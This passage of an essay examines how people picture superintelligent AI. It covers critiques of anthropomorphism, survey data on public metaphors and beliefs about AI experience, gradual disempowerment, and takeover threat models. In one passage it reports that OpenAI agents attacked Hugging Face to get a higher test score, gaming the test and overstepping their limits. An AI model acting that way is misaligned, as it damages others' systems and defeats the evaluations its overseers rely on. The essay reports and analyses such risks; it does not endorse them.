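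4. A superintelligent version of such a model makes no more sense than Douglas Adams's joke about a superintelligent shade of blue.

Rao adds that we can't establish superintelligence by extending a single measure, such as how many moves ahead a program looks. In a sense, he writes, a printed bus timetable looks 1,000 moves ahead. His warning about the measure is fair, but the comparison is poor because, as one reader pointed out, a timetable can't correct itself when roadworks divert the bus, whereas a chess program recalculates after every move.

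The first step is the weakest. To be dangerous, a system needs to choose actions that lead to some result and find ways around obstacles, but it doesn't need to feel anything. Deep Blue played as though it wanted to win, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved as though they wanted a higher test score. The attack did damage that Hugging Face's engineers had to repair, whether or not the agents were conscious.

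This was in some ways a normal engineering failure, as Rao could argue, and better barriers around the test might have prevented it. But most things engineers build, such as bridges, don't look for ways past barriers or inspections.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection to the argument on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion of Rao's essay under the same title, *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. Even if powerful AI does need a body, Byrnes wrote, people can build robots and train AI in them. Rao himself allows that this might give AI a point of view and then create a real problem of controlling it, but he thinks this is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real. He gives little reason for thinking it so unlikely. His third step is also weaker now, because companies that once trained models only on text and pictures from the internet now also use reinforcement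 learning.

Noema's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* likewise objects to the word "superhuman", because an AI tool is "dark inside" and current products are so far from being human. The objection is reasonable, since the word can make people sound like nothing more than a list of tasks, but it doesn't affect how much a system that outperforms us at those tasks could do.

### What people compare AI with

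According to *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, an essay based on a short speech, people tend to make one of two errors about AI's future. Some don't grasp how much AI will change, and discuss only whether it will worsen existing problems such as misinformation and bias. Others anthropomorphise it as an alien species that threatens human survival. The essay calls even "smarter than the smartest humans" too modest a description of superintelligence, because humans are just one species of African ape and other kinds of mind could be far stranger.

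The charge of giving AI human motives doesn't apply to everyone who fears extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to be indifferent to people rather than hostile, and they also warn against anthropomorphism. People who call AI "alien" often mean to stress how unlike us it could be, although the magazine covers show that we can give aliens human motives too.

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how the American public pictures AI. The researchers recruited 12,933 people through Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, about 1,000 in each of 12 months, and asked them to complete the sentence "AI is like…". Each month's sample closely matched the US population in gender, ethnicity, education and age. A program grouped 11,790 valid answers by similarity, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 types. The table shows some of these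 types.

| AI is like | Share of answers | Trend over the period |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | 10% | Unclear |
| A brain | 10% | Unclear |
| A search engine | 9% | Down |
| An assistant | 8% | Up |
| A robot | 8% | Up |
| A computer | 7% | Down |
| A genie | 4% | Unclear |
| A child | 4% | Up |
| A teacher | 3% | Up |
| A friend | 2% | Up |
| A god | 1% | Up |
| A thief | 0.5% | Unclear |

To measure how human-like each metaphor was, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to estimate which pronoun would fit the sentence best:

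score = log (probability of "he" or "she" ÷ probability of "it")

A metaphor counted as human-like if it scored above zero. "AI is a teacher" qualifies because "he is a teacher" is a much more likely sentence than "it is a teacher". The share of human-like metaphors grew by 34% over the period in relative terms, which is about the size of a rise from 30% to 40%. The metaphors also became 41% warmer (friendlier or kinder), while their competence score fell by 8%.

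These results suggest that when Americans picture AI as a person, they more often imagine a helper than a villain. Every type except the thief was warm on average. If people misjudge AI's motives, they may be trusting it too much. The answers also offer some support for the essay's first charge, since about 31% of them describe AI as a tool, search engine, computer or library, none of which does anything until somebody uses it. But that fairly described most chatbots at the time, and the question asked how AI works, not what it will become.

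The scoring is also crude. It rated "It grinds my gears" as warm. Someone who compared AI to a professor "because it always has the answer" may have been thinking only of its knowledge, yet the method would probably count the comparison as human-like.

People's metaphors for AI helped predict how much they trusted it and wanted to use it. Age, gender, ethnicity, survey date and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust, while Cheng and colleagues report that their model with metaphors explained 21%. This does not show that metaphors cause trust, since people who already trust AI may choose friendlier metaphors. Metaphors can sometimes change opinions. In older experiments, people who read about crime as a "virus" favoured rehabilitation more than people who read about it as a "beast". But Hou and colleagues tested human-like wording about AI and found little sign that it changed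 opinions.

### Superintelligence as a collective

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks it is a mistake to picture superintelligence as a single machine. In a talk on 19 November 2025, described in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. Corporations, democracies, religions and cultures can do things that no individual can. Weyl treats companies as a central example, although Bostrom's definition excludes them.

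Weyl describes how Japanese factories after the Second World War gave workers selected information about the whole production process. The workers used it to improve their own steps, though none could know everything about making a car. The lesson he draws for engineers from cases like this is that an AI system separated from people is dangerous because it lacks the feedback that would keep it stable, and less useful because it isn't part of how people work. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), published in Science, similarly departs from the usual debate about whether AI models are intelligent agents.

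Companies, too, can pursue goals in harmful ways without malice. A tobacco company can hide evidence that its product kills even if nobody there hates smokers, and the company itself feels nothing. Comparing AI with companies also points to remedies that societies already use against powerful organisations, such as audits, courts and competition.

But a company is made up of people who can refuse an order, leak a document or resign, and whose families breathe the same air as everyone else. If AI agents did every job, the company could keep its goals and lose all of these restraints. The comparison with today's companies therefore becomes less reassuring and less reliable as AI moves from assisting people to replacing them.

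### What jobs, prices and deaths leave out

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and governments through such replacement, without any sudden takeover. People have some direct control through voting and what they buy, but they also have influence because others need them. A government that depends on income tax wants its citizens to have jobs, and a ruler who needs soldiers has to care what soldiers think. If AI generated the revenue and did the fighting, rulers could ignore the public with much less harm to themselves.

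People's influence could shrink even as goods became cheaper and people lived longer, and the usual figures might not show it. Unemployment figures would show part of the change, but they would not distinguish between someone who lives on a generous payment and can vote to keep it, and someone who gets the same payment only as long as the government chooses.

Each step could also be an improvement. Collins (2026) notes in *A gradual disempowerment reading list* that a large body of research since the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book on the subject has found that statistical predictions can beat human judgement in some fields. A bank, a hospital and a welfare office might each be right to hand over a decision to software. Someone who checked the results one office at a time would find only better decisions, even if citizens could no longer get any of those decisions changed.

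David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that something similar happened to the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but they lost their position as most of the new wealth went to others. Many aristocratic families still stayed comfortable, because the people who gained power mostly respected their property. A group that loses influence can still live well, but it depends on the goodwill of whoever gained that influence.

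Those who gain influence may also be human. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI. If those people took over, most humans would lose their influence even though humanity as a whole kept it.

*Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence* predicts that the greatest effects will come from tools that "serve human interests too well", so that people need one another less. A man who gets all his advice and company from a machine may report that he is satisfied, but his report doesn't measure the effect on the neighbours who used to get advice and company from him.

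Effects on animals are even easier to miss. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year. AI could help farmers keep chickens more cheaply in worse conditions, or help scientists make meat without chickens. If both halved the price of a meal, they would seem equally good judged by price alone. None of the 13 areas in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys was about animals, though one was about the environment.

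### Beliefs about AI experience

AI systems might one day have interests of their own, if they can feel anything. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and a representative sample of 825 US adults. The survey defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, with perceptions and feelings such as pain. The table shows the median answers.

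| Chance that an AI system has subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

The medians don't show how widely respondents disagreed. The researchers' average for 2024 was 12%, far above their median of 1%, so some must have thought it quite likely that AI already had experiences.

The wording affected the answers here too. Some respondents gave a date for each probability instead of a probability for each date. In that group, the median date for a 90% chance was 2100 among researchers and 2075 among the public. Those dates are much earlier than the table suggests, probably because this version had no option for "never". The two versions produced closer dates for a 50% chance.

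Both groups put the chance that we could tell whether an AI had experiences at 60%. Combined with the researchers' 70% forecast for 2100, this gives a chance of roughly 28% (0.7 × 0.4) that such a system exists and nobody can tell. The figure is rough because it multiplies the medians of two separate questions. But people would not need to be sure before giving an AI any moral consideration. The median researcher wanted 65% confidence, and the median member of the public wanted 67%.

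Even when respondents imagined an AI that definitely had experiences, they thought mostly about its effects on people. Large majorities said it should be accountable for its actions and treat others well, but giving it civil and political rights was among the least popular ideas. Among the public, 59% thought such an AI would be more dangerous to humanity than one without experiences. Support for protecting its welfare was far below support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses.

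Beliefs about subjective experience could also affect how much people expect AI to do. Most of the public thought AI would need such experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no ability on the list that most researchers thought required it. Someone who thinks judges need feelings and machines can't have them has reason to expect courts to change little. The history of chess fits the researchers' view better, since computers came to beat the best human players with no sign that they had experiences.

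### The case for putting people first

Many people would reply that human policy ought to be about humans. Suleyman (2025), the chief executive of Microsoft AI, calls for a "Humanist Superintelligence" that is "always focused on human well-being". He has also called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous", as Dreksler and colleagues note. A company that sells AI has an obvious interest in having no obligations to its product, but the position doesn't depend on that interest. Most people see nothing wrong with parents caring more about their own children than about strangers, and governments answer to human voters.

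There are also practical reasons to count only human interests. Voters can tell whether they have lost their jobs or their electricity bills have gone up, but they can't check whether a data centre is suffering. If the law gave weight to AI's interests, companies could train their products to plead for whatever suited the company. And if AI systems could vote, an owner could win an election by running a million copies of one.

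These are strong reasons for caution about AI rights, but weaker reasons for ignoring animals, whose capacity for pain is much better established. Someone can also care most about people and still care somewhat about other beings, a view reflected in most countries' laws against animal cruelty.

Some people argue that a rule protecting every being that can feel would also protect humans better. If AI becomes more powerful than we are, a rule that puts whoever is in charge first would no longer favour us, but the wider rule would still cover us. However, the wider rule might allow trade-offs against humans. If a billion contented copies of an AI counted as much as a billion people, someone could argue for giving them our land and electricity.

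People's gradual loss of influence affects human interests, so even someone who cares only about people has good reason to count it. Voters could judge this loss if governments published suitable figures, such as the share of public revenue that comes from wages or the share of automated welfare decisions that a human official has the power to reverse.
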